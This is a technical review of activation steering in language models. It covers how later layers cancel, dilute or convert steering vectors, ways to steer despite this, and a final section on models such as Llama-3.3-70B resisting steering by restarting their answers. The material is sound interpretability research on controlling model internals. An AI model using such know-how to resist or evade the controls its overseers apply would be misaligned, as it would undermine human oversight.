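Error correction in superposition explains why a model might ignore a perturbation spread thinly over thousands of features, but not why it is much more sensitive to some directions than others when both stand for recognizable concepts. Later layers may give some features larger weights, since Ahmad and colleagues found larger responses in units whose input weights matched the injected signal more closely. The next layer may also amplify some directions instead of erasing them, as with the cluster of positive eigenvalues that Patrawala and colleagues found. The plateau experiments don't test either idea.

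It is also unclear whether an escaping direction corresponds to a single feature. *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors* describes a search that starts from a MELBO vector and looks for orthogonal vectors with a similar effect. More than 800 mutually orthogonal vectors made a model write code. They can't all be rough copies of one direction, because the squared cosines between any fixed direction and 800 mutually orthogonal vectors add up to at most 1. A typical cosine is therefore at most about 0.035, roughly what a random vector would have in 800 dimensions.

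Either a very small component along the right direction is enough when the vector is long, or many different directions lead off a plateau to the same behaviour in later layers. The first possibility fits the theory badly, because error correction should remove components that small. If the second is right, the response formula would leave out how those directions combine, because it gives each special direction a separate term. Measuring p for two perpendicular vectors that both produce code would help distinguish these possibilities, since the pairs tested so far combined different concepts.

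## What becomes of a steering vector in later layers

A steering vector long enough to leave the plateau still has to pass through every layer between the injection and the output. Some studies report that the injected change fades within a few layers, and others that it is still there at the end. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measured different things.

### Cancelled, diluted and converted signals

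The shift is the residual stream in the steered run minus the residual stream in a clean run on the same text. Right after the injection, the shift is the steering vector itself. At any later layer, it is the steering vector plus the resulting changes in the outputs of the layers in between.

A steering vector's share of the residual stream can fall in later layers for three reasons. Later components may cancel the vector by writing in the opposite direction. The rest of the stream may grow while the vector keeps its length, which dilutes the vector because the normalization before each layer divides everything by the length of the stream. Later layers may also convert the vector by reading it and writing its effects in other directions or at other token positions. Cancellation and dilution weaken steering, but conversion may produce the behaviour the experimenter wanted.

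Suppose the clean stream has length 10, and the injected vector has length 5 and is perpendicular to it. The table shows the values four measures would give in each case a few layers later. In the converted case, later layers have removed 4 units of the injected vector and written 4 units in a new direction, perpendicular to both the clean stream and the injected vector.

| Case | Clean stream's length | Projection on the vector | Projection ÷ stream length | Cosine with clean run | Length of whole shift ÷ stream length |
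|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just after injection | 10 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| Cancelled | 10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.995 | 0.10 |
| Diluted | 50 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.995 | 0.10 |
| Converted | 10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.41 |

In all three cases (cancellation, dilution and conversion), the projection falls to a tenth of the stream's length. The raw projection distinguishes dilution because it stays at 5 only in that case. The length of the whole shift distinguishes conversion because most of the shift now lies in the new direction. The cosine with the clean run is the least useful measure because it is the same for cancellation and dilution.

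A large shift in a new direction may not affect the output. To find out whether it does, the experimenter has to remove the original vector at a later layer and check whether the change in behaviour remains.

### Fading projections

Hahami and colleagues found that the raw projection decays exponentially in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which dilution can't explain. They report the decay as a curve, without a rate. They also define the ratio between the lengths of the disturbed and clean streams but give no values for it. Their results don't include the size of the whole shift, so the decay is compatible with both cancellation and conversion.

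Other measurements in the same model suggest conversion. In the five-sentence test, with an injection of strength 6 at layer 2, every head in layer 3 turned its attention toward the right sentence. Heads in layers 4 to 8 did so 67% to 97% of the time on average. In layers 20 to 31 the figure fell to 37%, still above the 20% expected by chance.

The researchers applied the logit lens at the final token, converting the residual stream into logits after each layer as if the model ended there. The right sentence number ranked first 28% of the time at layer 4, 60% by layer 12 and 72% by layer 20. So information about the injection became easier to read at the final token while the injected direction lost strength.

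Later layers also retain some information about an injection's strength. When the same vector was injected into two sentences at layer 3, with strength 3 in one and 7 in the other, the model identified the stronger injection 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

However, both tasks only require the model to locate a disturbance, so the model's success doesn't mean that the concept behind the vector, such as betrayal, also survived. Later layers could preserve the information that one sentence is unusual while cancelling whatever would have made the model write about betrayal.

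### Fading probe readings

A concept's direction changes from layer to layer, so Bigelow and colleagues used a separate linear probe for each layer. They trained the probes on 2,500 short stories to predict how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct would rate a story for emotions such as happiness. They then used one probe's weights to steer the model toward happiness.

Adding the steering vector at layer 8 alone raised the happiness reading at that layer, but the increase disappeared a few layers later. Adding vectors at every layer from 7 to 14 produced an increase that lasted to the output.

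Training a separate probe at each layer accounts for changes in a concept's direction but not for dilution. If activations grow longer with depth, including the part that represents happiness, later probes need smaller weights to give the same ratings. A steering vector that stayed in the residual stream at constant length would then give a smaller reading at each successive layer, even though no component had counteracted it.

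Steering may also have a weak effect because of how the vector was chosen. A probe's weights give the best direction for reading a concept from ordinary activations, but activations may move in a different direction when the concept changes. Suppose happiness raises entry A of the activation, while an unrelated property raises A and B together. The best probe computes A minus B, because the subtraction removes the unrelated property. Steering along A minus B therefore lowers B, which happiness doesn't do, and later layers may respond weakly or not at all to such a change.

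Difference-in-means vectors come from the activations of real texts, so they don't have this problem. This may be why they worked from a single layer. They also affected unintended emotions less than the probe vectors did, but their largest effect on the intended emotion was smaller. The study doesn't test whether the difference between reading and writing directions explains these results.

Steering at eight layers also adds more in total, but simple cancellation can't explain why the effect lasts. Suppose each layer removed half of the disturbance it received. A single injection of size 1 would fall to 0.06 after four layers, which fits the first result. Eight such injections in consecutive layers would build up to about 2 by layer 14, but halving at each of the model's 17 remaining layers would leave less than 0.0001 at the output.

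Something must therefore weaken the removal of the vector after layer 14. The eight injections together may have pushed the activations off their plateau, to a point where later layers no longer bring them back. Or later layers may correct less in general, which would fit the finding by Patrawala and colleagues that adjacent-layer correction is strongest in the first two-thirds of the network. Testing a single injection as large as all eight combined would help distinguish these explanations.

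### Activations that return to their usual path

Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, replaced activations instead of adding a vector to them. They recorded the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B on Wikipedia text before each of its 64 attention and MLP layers. They then found the plane defined by the two directions along which these activations vary most.

The researchers laid a grid of points over this plane, typically ten by ten. They turned each point back into a full activation and substituted it for the model's own at a chosen layer, a step they call teleporting. They then plotted the direction each teleported activation moved over the next six layers. As a control, they ran the model undisturbed on the line "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that."

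Activations teleported at layers 7, 15 and 23 tended to move back toward the control's path. Those teleported at layer 0 often ended far from it. Those teleported at layer 31 scattered even more, but that is the last layer, so almost nothing after it could bring an activation back. The researchers describe the returns as a sign of stable channels that may correct errors.

The evidence for correction is weak. Teleporting an activation moves it and also erases everything outside the plane, which includes most of what the stream held about the text. Later layers may then write roughly what they always write at that depth. Since the stream grows with depth, paths from very different starting points would look more and more alike even if no layer had removed the displacement. The plots also show only two of 4,096 directions, so they can't show whether later layers convert the displacement into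 other directions.

Fernando and Guitchounts report that the squared distance from the control was lower for the middle layers than for the first and last, but give no figures. They also caution that teleporting may not show how the model responds to subtler changes. Most steering vectors are subtler in at least one respect, because they leave the rest of the activation in place.

### Shifts that change direction

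*Small Vectors, Big Effects* tracked the direction of the total shift in activations caused by steering vectors trained for reasoning. In its main model, the 28-layer Qwen2.5-Math-7B, adding a vector at any single layer from 0 to 22 raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 14% to 35–40%, compared with 43% for vectors at all layers.

To see how an early vector changes as it passes through the network, the researchers measured the shift it produced at each later layer and calculated two cosine similarities. The first, between the shift at each token and the average shift over the dataset, measures how consistent the effect is across texts. The second is between the shift and the vector trained for that later layer. The results below are for the vector injected at layer 0.

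| Layer | Cosine with the average shift | Cosine with the layer's own trained vector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| 7 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| 14 | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| 20 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| 25 | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| 27 | 0.57 | 0.12 |

At layer 25, the shift from the early steering vector is almost at right angles to the vector trained at that layer. The shift starts out the same for every token, but by layer 25 only about a tenth of its squared length (0.31²) lies along the average direction, and the rest varies with the text.

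The researchers also trained new vectors at layers 14 and 15 that had to be orthogonal to the original ones, and neither performed as well as the original. Yet the shift from an early vector is nearly orthogonal to the original vectors when it reaches these layers, and it still gives most of the improvement. This may be because the shift can vary from token to token, whereas the new vectors were fixed.

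The pattern was similar in the second model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but the shifts were least consistent in the middle of the network. For the vector injected at layer 0, the cosine similarity with the average shift fell to 0.24 at layer 11 and rose to 0.57 at the last layer.

In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, steering vectors injected at different layers caused similar average shifts at the model's output. The cosine similarity between any two of these shifts was at least 0.75, except for the shift from the vector trained at the last layer, which had a cosine similarity of about 0.21 to the others. That vector mainly makes the model begin its answer with "To", and adding this word to the prompt gave about three quarters of the vector's gain in accuracy.

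The vectors may agree at the output because the researchers trained them all for the same reward on the same problems, so they all had to produce the same kind of answer. To show that later layers guide any injected change toward a common endpoint, one would need to find the same convergence in vectors trained for different purposes, or in random ones. The comparison also uses average shifts, and for the vector from layer 0, the average direction accounts for only about a third of the squared length of a typical shift at the last layer.

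Both measures ignore length, so the study doesn't show whether the shifts grew or shrank. However, vectors at layers 23 and 24 reached only 21% accuracy, compared with 36% at layer 22 and 38% at layer 25, which points to a loss. The researchers traced this loss to the normalization at the input of layer 25, since a vector trained just after this step largely regained the performance. Vectors from earlier layers pass through the same normalization but did much better, perhaps because the layers in between had already converted them into something that the normalization affects less.

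### Adding a vector and subtracting it later

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested for conversion by intervening a second time. They used function vectors, which come from averaging the outputs of a few attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task. A prompt might contain ten English words with their Spanish translations, followed by a new word to translate. If the translations are shuffled so that each word has the wrong one, the examples no longer demonstrate the task. Adding the function vector at the final token can make the model perform the task anyway.

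In the second intervention, the researchers added the vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one, leaving in place whatever the layers in between had written. If those layers had converted the vector into another representation of the task, the model should still do the task after the subtraction.

One experiment used eight vectors each for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, covering four word tasks. In each model, seven of the eight clearly steered better than comparison vectors. For all fourteen of these, subtraction removed the task-specific effect until late in the network. A large part of the effect first survived subtraction at layers 22 to 24 of 28 in Qwen and 18 to 25 of 32 in Llama.

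This means that early layers didn't turn the vector into a task representation that works without it. Later layers can't have cancelled the vectors completely either, because the vectors steered the model when the researchers left them in. The simplest account is that the vector stays in the stream until layers near the output use it. In a supplementary test, adding the vector only after the last layer had almost no effect, which suggests that some layers have to process it. The researchers don't rely on this test because it missed a numerical tolerance they had set in advance.

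Comparison vectors of the same size began to affect the answer at layers 9 to 15 in Qwen and 8 to 10 in Llama. An effect that survives subtraction after those layers may therefore come from the size of the disturbance and not from a representation of the task.

The subtraction can also remove too much. In the converted case from the first table, the shift was 1 unit along the vector and 4 units in a new direction. Subtracting the original 5 units would leave −4 units along the vector, which would steer the model against the task and could hide an effect of the new direction. A cleaner test would subtract only the 1 unit that remained along the vector. If the early layers of Qwen and Llama had removed part of the vector while converting it, the actual test could have missed the conversion.

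Subtraction tests for conversion, but distinguishing cancellation from dilution requires measuring the raw projection. Hahami and colleagues measured the raw projection and Shih and colleagues ran the subtraction, but no study did both on the same vectors. The other three studies did neither.

### Steering at the size of natural changes

Steering vectors that survive the later layers may do so because they are large. For each task, Shih and colleagues measured the distance between the final token's activation on the correct prompt and its activation on the shuffled one. The typical distance was 2.74 in Qwen and 0.78 in Llama. The vectors that steered well had lengths of 210.8 in Qwen and 20.2 in Llama, 77 and 26 times those distances.

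A test of whether steering also works at the natural size used one task per model, changing verbs from present to past tense in Qwen and translating English to Spanish in Llama. The injection layer was 7 in Qwen and 8 in Llama. Each intervention was scored on 64 new prompts by how much it raised the log-probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one. The reference intervention, whose score was set to 1, replaced the final token's activation at the injection layer and every later layer with its value from the correct prompt.

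| Intervention on the shuffled prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector at full length | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Function vector shortened to the natural distance | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Correct prompt's activation, at the injection layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Another task's function vector, at the same full length | 0.67 | −0.03 |
| Random vector, at the same full length | 0.18 | −0.32 |

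At its natural size, the vector did almost nothing. Inserting the activation that the model produces on the correct prompt at one layer also did almost nothing. Length alone wasn't enough in Llama, where only the right task's vector worked. But in Qwen, another task's vector worked slightly better than the right one, so a vector's success there is little evidence of which task it represents.

Either plateaus or cancellation would explain why the small interventions failed, but the interventions could also have failed without any resistance if they were made too early. The heads that supply these vectors appear to be in layers 16 to 18 of Qwen and layer 13 of Llama, well after the injection at layer 7 or 8. At that point, the final token may not yet hold much information about the task. Inserting its activation from the correct prompt would then change little, because later heads would still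 gather their information from the shuffled examples.

A small edit did work in the same study. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to track a changing state and write it down after each move. At layer 12, they replaced the part of the activation that encoded one hidden bit of the current state with its value for the opposite bit. The next state followed the edited bit in 80% of cases on one version of the task and 91% on another, compared with about 2% for the same kind of edit in random directions. On one version, when the model generated its own text, the change also carried through the next three states about 86% of the time.

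Function vectors were nearly as effective on the first version, at 64%, but the change they made was 2.2 times as long and lay mostly outside the directions that encoded the state. A model can therefore carry forward a modest change if later layers read the directions in which it lies. A vector that misses these directions may need to be longer. This evidence comes from a model trained to write its state at a known position, so the experimenters knew what to edit, which is not the case for ordinary concepts such as honesty.

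### A limit on cancellation

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) gives a mathematical reason why a long enough vector must survive. If h is the stream at the injection layer, the final stream is

h + αv + R(α)

where R(α) is the sum of everything that the later layers write in the steered run. Each of these layers normalizes its input before using it, so a longer input doesn't make its output grow without limit. Every entry of R(α) therefore stays below some constant, however large α is.

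Suppose the later layers can write at most 30 units against a vector. They can cancel an injection of 20 units completely, but at least 70 units of an injection of 100 will remain. As the strength increases further, the term αv outweighs everything else in the residual stream. After the final normalization, the logits then depend almost entirely on the vector rather than the text, which is one reason very strong steering produces nonsense.

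The proof doesn't give the strength at which cancellation starts to fail, and the constant could be so large that later layers can cancel every vector of practical length. But the proof does show that the exponential decay Hahami and colleagues found can't hold at every strength. If each layer removed a fixed share of the vector, the total removed would grow in proportion to α and eventually exceed the limit. Patrawala and colleagues saw a similar limit in a single layer, where the correction generally stopped growing once the previous layer's output was more than three times its usual size.

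## How to steer despite compensation, and how to test for it

Later layers can write only so much against an injected vector, so the simplest way to steer despite them is to inject more. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic. They steered it by clamping single latents, which they call features. Clamping holds a feature's activation at a chosen value c, whatever the text. If the feature's ordinary activation is f and its direction is the unit vector d, clamping adds

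(c − f)d

to the residual stream. When they clamped a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its highest observed activation, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

### Why steering may need large multipliers

Patrawala and colleagues suggest that steering takes such extreme values because the vector has to exceed what adjacent-layer correction can remove. They cite their scaling experiment, in which the correction weakened once they amplified a layer's output strongly enough. They describe the turning point as double the usual output, but in their detailed results it is more than triple. They did not run a steering experiment, and they present this explanation as a possibility.

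A large multiplier can help in two ways, depending on how later layers counteract the steering vector. If they always remove 80% of it, ten times the strength leaves ten times as much, so the multiplier makes up for a proportional loss. Steering has to exceed a threshold only if there is a cap on the total amount they can remove.

Ordinary correction by the next layer looks too weak to require steering at ten times the strength. The next layer typically removes about a fifth of what the previous one wrote, so 1.25 times the strength would make up for it. The loss could be much larger along directions that the next layer erases almost completely, but nobody has shown that the Golden Gate Bridge feature lies along one of them. Steering GPT-2 or Phi models, which lack the correction, would be a useful test of whether they need smaller multipliers.

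One of several rival explanations is that the vector is poorly estimated. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, steered Gemma2-2B toward seven concepts, such as football and clouds. Their Mean-AcT method shifts activations by a difference in means, while Linear-AcT also rescales each entry of the activation so that its spread matches its spread on the target texts. At the same layers, Linear-AcT worked best at a strength of about 1 and Mean-AcT at about 2.5. They attribute the gap to Mean-AcT matching the target activations less closely.

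A feature may also detect a concept without causing the model to write about it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives the example of a feature in layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model that responds to the word "primary". Moderate steering along this feature didn't bring the concept into the text, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary".

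*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* raises a related doubt about labels. The Golden Gate Bridge feature is usually active on text unrelated to the bridge, so its name fits only high activations. This could explain why steering fails at low strengths, but not why the feature had to be clamped above its highest observed activation.

Multipliers from different methods aren't on the same scale. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses a default multiplier of 1, which adds the full average difference in activations between two sets of texts, whereas clamping changes one feature among up to a few hundred active on a typical token.

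### How compensation distorts conclusions

If an injection at one layer doesn't change the output, the model may still use that direction. Later layers may have cancelled the vector, it may have been too short to leave the activation plateau, or it may have been added where later layers no longer use it. *Line of Sight* (2025) reports that, in a model that takes images as well as text, vectors of the same size had less effect when added to the image tokens at deeper layers. The researchers suspected that late layers no longer use these tokens, so they set the residual stream to zero at every image token at a given layer and measured how coherent the model's description of the image remained. The same check can show whether a failed injection was made at too late a layer.

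Steering that succeeds at an unnatural strength is equally hard to interpret. It shows that a large push along the direction can produce the behaviour, but on ordinary text the model may produce it in some other way. The function vectors that Shih and colleagues tested have this problem, because they were far longer than the natural difference between prompts. In the "primary" example, an experimenter who only counted words about schools would have recorded a success.

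Compensation also distorts comparisons between layers and directions. Suppose later layers cancel 90% of vector A and 10% of vector B. When both are added at equal strength, B looks far more important, even if the model depends on both equally in ordinary runs.

### Steering at several layers

Adding a vector at several layers replaces what the layers in between remove. In *Stories in Space*, this made a happiness reading persist to the output. If every layer removes a fifth of the disturbance it receives, an injection of size 10 at the first of ten layers shrinks to 1.3 by the tenth. Ten injections of size 1, one per layer, add the same total but leave 4.5 at the tenth layer.

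According to *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026), steering traditionally used one layer, but recent work has succeeded with several or all layers. The study compares steering at three single layers, at the block of neighbouring layers around each, and at all layers. Each setting has its own grid of strengths. Separate grids are needed because the same strength α adds far more in total when it applies to every layer.

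The strength also has to mean the same thing at different depths, since the stream usually grows. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026), a study of a speech model, scales a vector of length 1 by the median length of the stream at each layer. At layer l the code adds

α · max(0, 1 − l/31) · m(l) · d/‖d‖

where m(l) is the median length and d the direction. The middle factor reduces the dose with depth, so with α = 0.30 the injection is 20% of the stream's length at layer 10 and 6% at layer 25.

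### Estimating each vector with the earlier ones in place

Steering vectors computed separately for each layer from undisturbed runs may add too much when used together. Suppose the average activation on ordinary texts is 1.0 below the target at each of two layers. If we add 1.0 at the first layer and 0.7 of it remains at the second, the second layer needs only 0.3 more. Adding the full 1.0 there raises the total shift to 1.7.

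Mean-AcT avoids this by estimating the vectors in order:

1. Average the activations at the first layer over the source texts (toxic ones, say) and over the target texts (non-toxic ones). The difference is the first vector.
2. Run the source texts again with this vector in place, and average the activations at the next layer.
3. Subtract this new average from the target average to get the next vector, and continue through the model.

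At layer k the vector is

r(k) = μ_target(k) − μ_source(k)

where μ_source(k) comes from runs with all earlier vectors in place. In the example, the method would measure the remaining gap and add 0.3. If the next layer had cancelled the first vector completely, it would add 1.0. The vectors therefore make up for whatever the layers in between remove, on average over the texts used to estimate them.

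Estimating the steering vectors in order instead of separately has a small measured benefit. Rodríguez and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts that tend to elicit toxic text and scored the continuations with a classifier. Without steering, about 4% were toxic in Gemma2-2B and 5.8% in Llama3-8B. Mean-AcT with separately estimated vectors reduced this to 0.62% and 1.40%. Estimating them in order reduced it to 0.54% and 1.38%, but the differences between the two methods are within the variation between runs.

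Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, apply a similar idea to several personality traits at once. They train each new vector on activations that the earlier vectors have shifted by random amounts, so it should still work when a user changes the strengths. When they chained separately trained vectors, the text became incoherent before the traits had changed much. This interference between traits differs from self-repair but has a related source, since an early injection changes the activations to which a later vector is added.

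### Feedback controllers

Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, treat the layers as steps in a control problem. A controller compares a system's state with a target and corrects the difference, as a thermostat does with temperature. Here the state is the average activation on the source texts, and the error at layer k is the remaining gap r(k). Mean-AcT corrects in proportion to the current gap. The researchers add two terms, and the vector at layer k becomes

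u(k) = K_p r(k) + K_i Σ r(j) + K_d [r(k) − r(k−1)]

with the sum over all earlier layers j. K_p, K_i and K_d are chosen numbers, the gains. The integral term, the one with K_i, grows while a gap persists. The derivative term, with K_d, responds to how fast the gap changes.

Their argument for the integral term starts from an approximation of how the average gap e changes between layers:

e(k+1) = A[e(k) − u(k)] + w

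A describes what a layer does to a small change in its input, and w is a disturbance that captures the differences between individual texts. A layer that kept writing the original concept back into the stream would also act like a constant w. With a constant w, proportional correction settles at a gap above zero, because w reopens the gap at every layer and the correction shrinks as the gap does. The table shows a one-dimensional example with invented values of A = 0.9, w = 0.1, K_p = 0.5 and a starting gap of 1.

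| Layers after the start | Gap, proportional term only | Gap, with an integral term (K_i = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.20 | −0.08 |
| 7 | 0.18 | −0.11 |

The proportional term alone leaves a lasting gap of about 0.18. With the integral term, the gap closes, overshoots zero, and then slowly returns toward it. The same lasting gap and overshoot appeared in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, where the derivative term reduced the overshoot. Even in theory, the integral term can cancel only the part of w that lies in directions the steering can reach through the layer.

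On the toxicity test, the full controller had a lower toxicity rate than ordered Mean-AcT in both Gemma2-2B (0.51% versus 0.68%) and Llama3-8B (0.72% versus 1.21%), but the error ranges overlap in both models. Rodríguez and colleagues had measured 0.54% for ordered Mean-AcT in Gemma2-2B, so two measurements of the same method differ by almost as much as the controller's improvement in that model. The controller also has three gains to tune instead of one.

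Nguyen and colleagues use feedback only to estimate the vectors, which they compute in advance from averages over a dataset. If later layers cancel more of the steering than usual on a particular text, the controller can't adjust.

### Choosing directions by their downstream effect

An experimenter can look for directions that later layers don't remove, instead of replacing what those layers do remove. MELBO does this by maximizing the change at a late layer. Patrawala and colleagues suggest using the Jacobian to find directions that the next layer doesn't correct, but they haven't tried it.

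Arad and colleagues test each autoencoder feature by running the model to its end, so any opposition on the way lowers the feature's score. They first find the 20 tokens whose logits the feature's direction would raise most if it went straight to the output. They then run the prompt "In my experience," with the feature amplified by a factor of 10, and take whichever of the 20 tokens now ranks highest. Its rank r and probability p give

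P = (1 − r/|V|)p

where |V| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The output score is P with the feature amplified minus P without. The "primary" feature scored 0.000005, while a feature for "hair" in layer 22 scored 0.81 and produced fluent text about hair.

One experiment scored 100 random features per layer in two Gemma 2 models and counted how often the 20 tokens used to score each feature appeared in short texts generated while steering with it. These tokens appeared an average of 0.5 to 0.6 times per text across all features, and 1.1 to 1.4 times across features scoring at least 0.9. Randomly selecting the same number of features didn't improve on the overall average. The test is partly circular because the same tokens determine both a feature's score and whether steering counts as successful. High scores also occur mostly in the last third of the layers, where few later layers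 remain to counteract steering, but selecting by score helped within that third too.

AxBench, an independent benchmark for steering, gives a fairer test. In layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, features scored 0.293 without selection and 0.546 with it. In layer 31, they scored 0.387 and 0.470. The researchers' claim of a two- to threefold improvement compares the scores after selection with AxBench's earlier figures for autoencoder features, 0.191 and 0.140. Features scored higher than that even without selection, so part of the improvement must come from other differences in how the researchers steered. Prompting the model scored about 1.07.

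Selecting features by their statistics on text is less reliable. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that adding more top-ranked features didn't steadily improve steering under any of the ranking methods it tried. But the output score measures the response to a very large push, so it may miss features that matter at ordinary strengths.

### A procedure for detecting compensation

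Checks that different studies have used separately can be combined in one experiment:

1. **Inject at several strengths.** Include the natural difference between texts with and without the concept, and some larger values. Hoppe and colleagues set the upper limit where perplexity rises by 50% or coherence falls by a quarter.
2. **Rerun with later components frozen.** Hold every later attention and MLP output, and the final normalization scale, at its value from the clean run. The vector then reaches the end unchanged, and the change in the output is its direct effect.
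3. **Compare with random vectors of the same length.** Differences between randomly paired real activations, as in the superellipse test, are a stricter control.
4. **Record both projection and behaviour.** Neither is a reliable guide to the other.

In this example, with invented numbers, an experimenter adds a vector for formality after layer 10 of a 32-layer model, where the residual stream's length is 20. Formal and informal texts typically differ by 4 units along this vector. The behavioural measure is the logit of "Sincerely" minus the logit of "Cheers" at the end of a letter.

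| Strength | Projection left at the end | Same, random vectors | Rise in lead, later layers frozen | Rise in lead, normal run | Rise in lead, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 3.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 8 | 2 | 7.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| 16 | 6 | 14.4 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| 32 | 20 | 28.8 | 1.6 | 5.0 | 0.9 |

At strength 4, later layers remove three quarters of the vector but only a tenth of a random one, so they oppose this direction in particular. An experimenter who tested only that strength might miss this and conclude that the direction hardly matters. As the strength increases, later layers remove 3, 6, 10 and 12 units. The amount grows in proportion to the strength at first and then flattens, which suggests a limit to how much they can remove.

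In the frozen runs, each unit adds 0.05 logits directly, so the 6 units that survive at strength 16 account for 0.3 of the 1.5 logits. The other 1.2 must come from later layers that read the vector and wrote output favouring "Sincerely". At strength 32, random vectors also raise the lead, and the injected vector is longer than the stream vector it is added to, so part of the 5.0 logits is probably a response to the disturbance and is little evidence of how the model ordinarily uses the direction.

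To find which layers oppose the steering vector, the experimenter freezes one layer at a time and lets the others respond. Suppose freezing layer 11 at steering strength 8 raises the surviving projection from 2 to 5 and the lead from 0.2 to 0.7. That would mean layer 11 was opposing the vector. The 5 units directly add only 0.25 of the 0.7 lead, so later layers do use the direction when more of it reaches them. The shares found this way needn't add up to the total opposition, because freezing one layer changes what later layers receive.

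The row for strength 4 is evidence about whether the model uses the direction in ordinary runs, because a shift of that size is natural. If none of 20 random vectors raised the lead by more than 0.03, the rise of 0.1 is a real but weak effect. The next test would be to shift formal letters by 4 units in the opposite direction and check whether the lead falls by a similar amount.

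## Models that correct themselves in their text while being steered

A language model runs through all its layers once for each token it writes, and each run, or forward pass, takes the text so far as input. A steered model can therefore write something wrong and then correct itself in response to that text, even if its layers do nothing to weaken the steering vector.

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, found that Llama-3.3-70B can correct itself while being steered. In one example, they asked how to calculate probability while adding a vector associated with lists of body positions. The model first said that the method depends on whether one is standing or sitting. The researchers were still adding the vector when the model wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability properly, apart from a stray reference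 to Snell's law, which belongs to optics. They call this endogenous steering resistance, meaning that the model returns to the question without outside help.

### How often it happens

The researchers tested Llama-3.3-70B, Llama-3.1-8B and three Gemma-2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on 38 practical questions, such as how to organize a closet. They steered the models along latents, which are directions found by a sparse autoencoder. For each question, they excluded the 100 latents most active in the model's ordinary answer, so that the steered topic would be unrelated to the question. They also excluded abstract latents, because a drift toward an abstract topic is harder to spot.

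The researchers added the vector at every token of the answer. Because some latents affect the text more strongly than others, they set the strength separately for each latent, so that the model's first attempt scored about 30 out of 100 on average. Without steering, the average score was about 90.

Another language model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, split each response into attempts wherever the text explicitly started over, and scored each attempt on how well it answered the question and avoided the steered topic. A response counts as a success if it contains a restart and the last attempt scores higher than the first.

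Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered responses and improved in 3.8%, or about 185 responses. The other four models restarted in at most 1.2% of responses and improved in fewer than 1%. None of the 7,892 unsteered responses contained a restart. The behaviour therefore results from steering, but it is rare even in Llama-3.3-70B.

The difference between models may come partly from the choice of steering layer, as well as from size, architecture or training. The researchers steered Llama-3.3-70B at layer 33 of 80, 41% of the way through, and the other models at 48% to 62%. They chose layer 33 because it gave clearer results, and they suggest that steering earlier leaves more layers to process and perhaps correct the disturbance.

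The effect also appears with steering vectors that don't come from sparse autoencoders. The researchers built contrastive vectors by taking the activations on random Wikipedia article titles and subtracting the average activation. Llama-3.3-70B improved its answer in 3.6% of the 278 responses steered with these vectors. That is about ten responses, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.0% to 6.5%.

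Restarts are most common when the steering strength is slightly below its calibrated value. With a weaker vector the answer stays on topic, so there is little to correct, and with a much stronger vector the text becomes repetitive nonsense.

### Prompting and fine-tuning

Instructing Llama-3.3-70B to stop and return to the topic if it went off track raised the share of its responses containing a restart from 7.4% to 31.7%. The share in which a restart improved the answer rose from 3.8% to 14.8%. About half of the restarts improved the answer with or without the instruction, so the instruction did not make each restart more likely to succeed.

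Fine-tuning had a similar result in Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers generated answers that begin off topic, admit the mistake and then answer the question. They trained the model only on the part from the admission onward, so that it wouldn't learn to go off topic. With more of these examples in the training data, the model restarted more often under steering, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed about the same. McKenzie and colleagues report on their project page that the success rate rose from 0.4% to 18.3%, compared with 2.2% for prompting alone.

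One explanation is that the model learned to imitate restarts without learning to correct itself. Another is that the steering vector limits the quality of whatever the model writes after a restart. The training examples came from unsteered text, so training a model while the vector is active would help distinguish between these explanations.

### The same text without the vector

The researchers tested whether the model has to be steered at the moment it restarts an answer. They began new answers with the openings of off-topic answers that the steered model had written, then let Llama-3.3-70B continue without a steering vector.

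| Condition | Responses with a restart | Restarts that improved the answer |
|---|---|---|
| No vector, after 500 characters of off-topic text | 7.0% | about 95% |
| No vector, after 1,100 characters | 13.5% | about 95% |
| No vector, after 1,500 characters | 11.3% | about 95% |
| No vector, after 2,000 characters | 11.9% | about 95% |
| Vector active throughout, same questions | 2–3% | about 50% |

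In the first four conditions, the model's activations contain no injected vector, so its layers have nothing to cancel. It still restarts more often than the steered model does. Off-topic text alone can therefore trigger a restart, and the vector seems to make restarts rarer and less successful.

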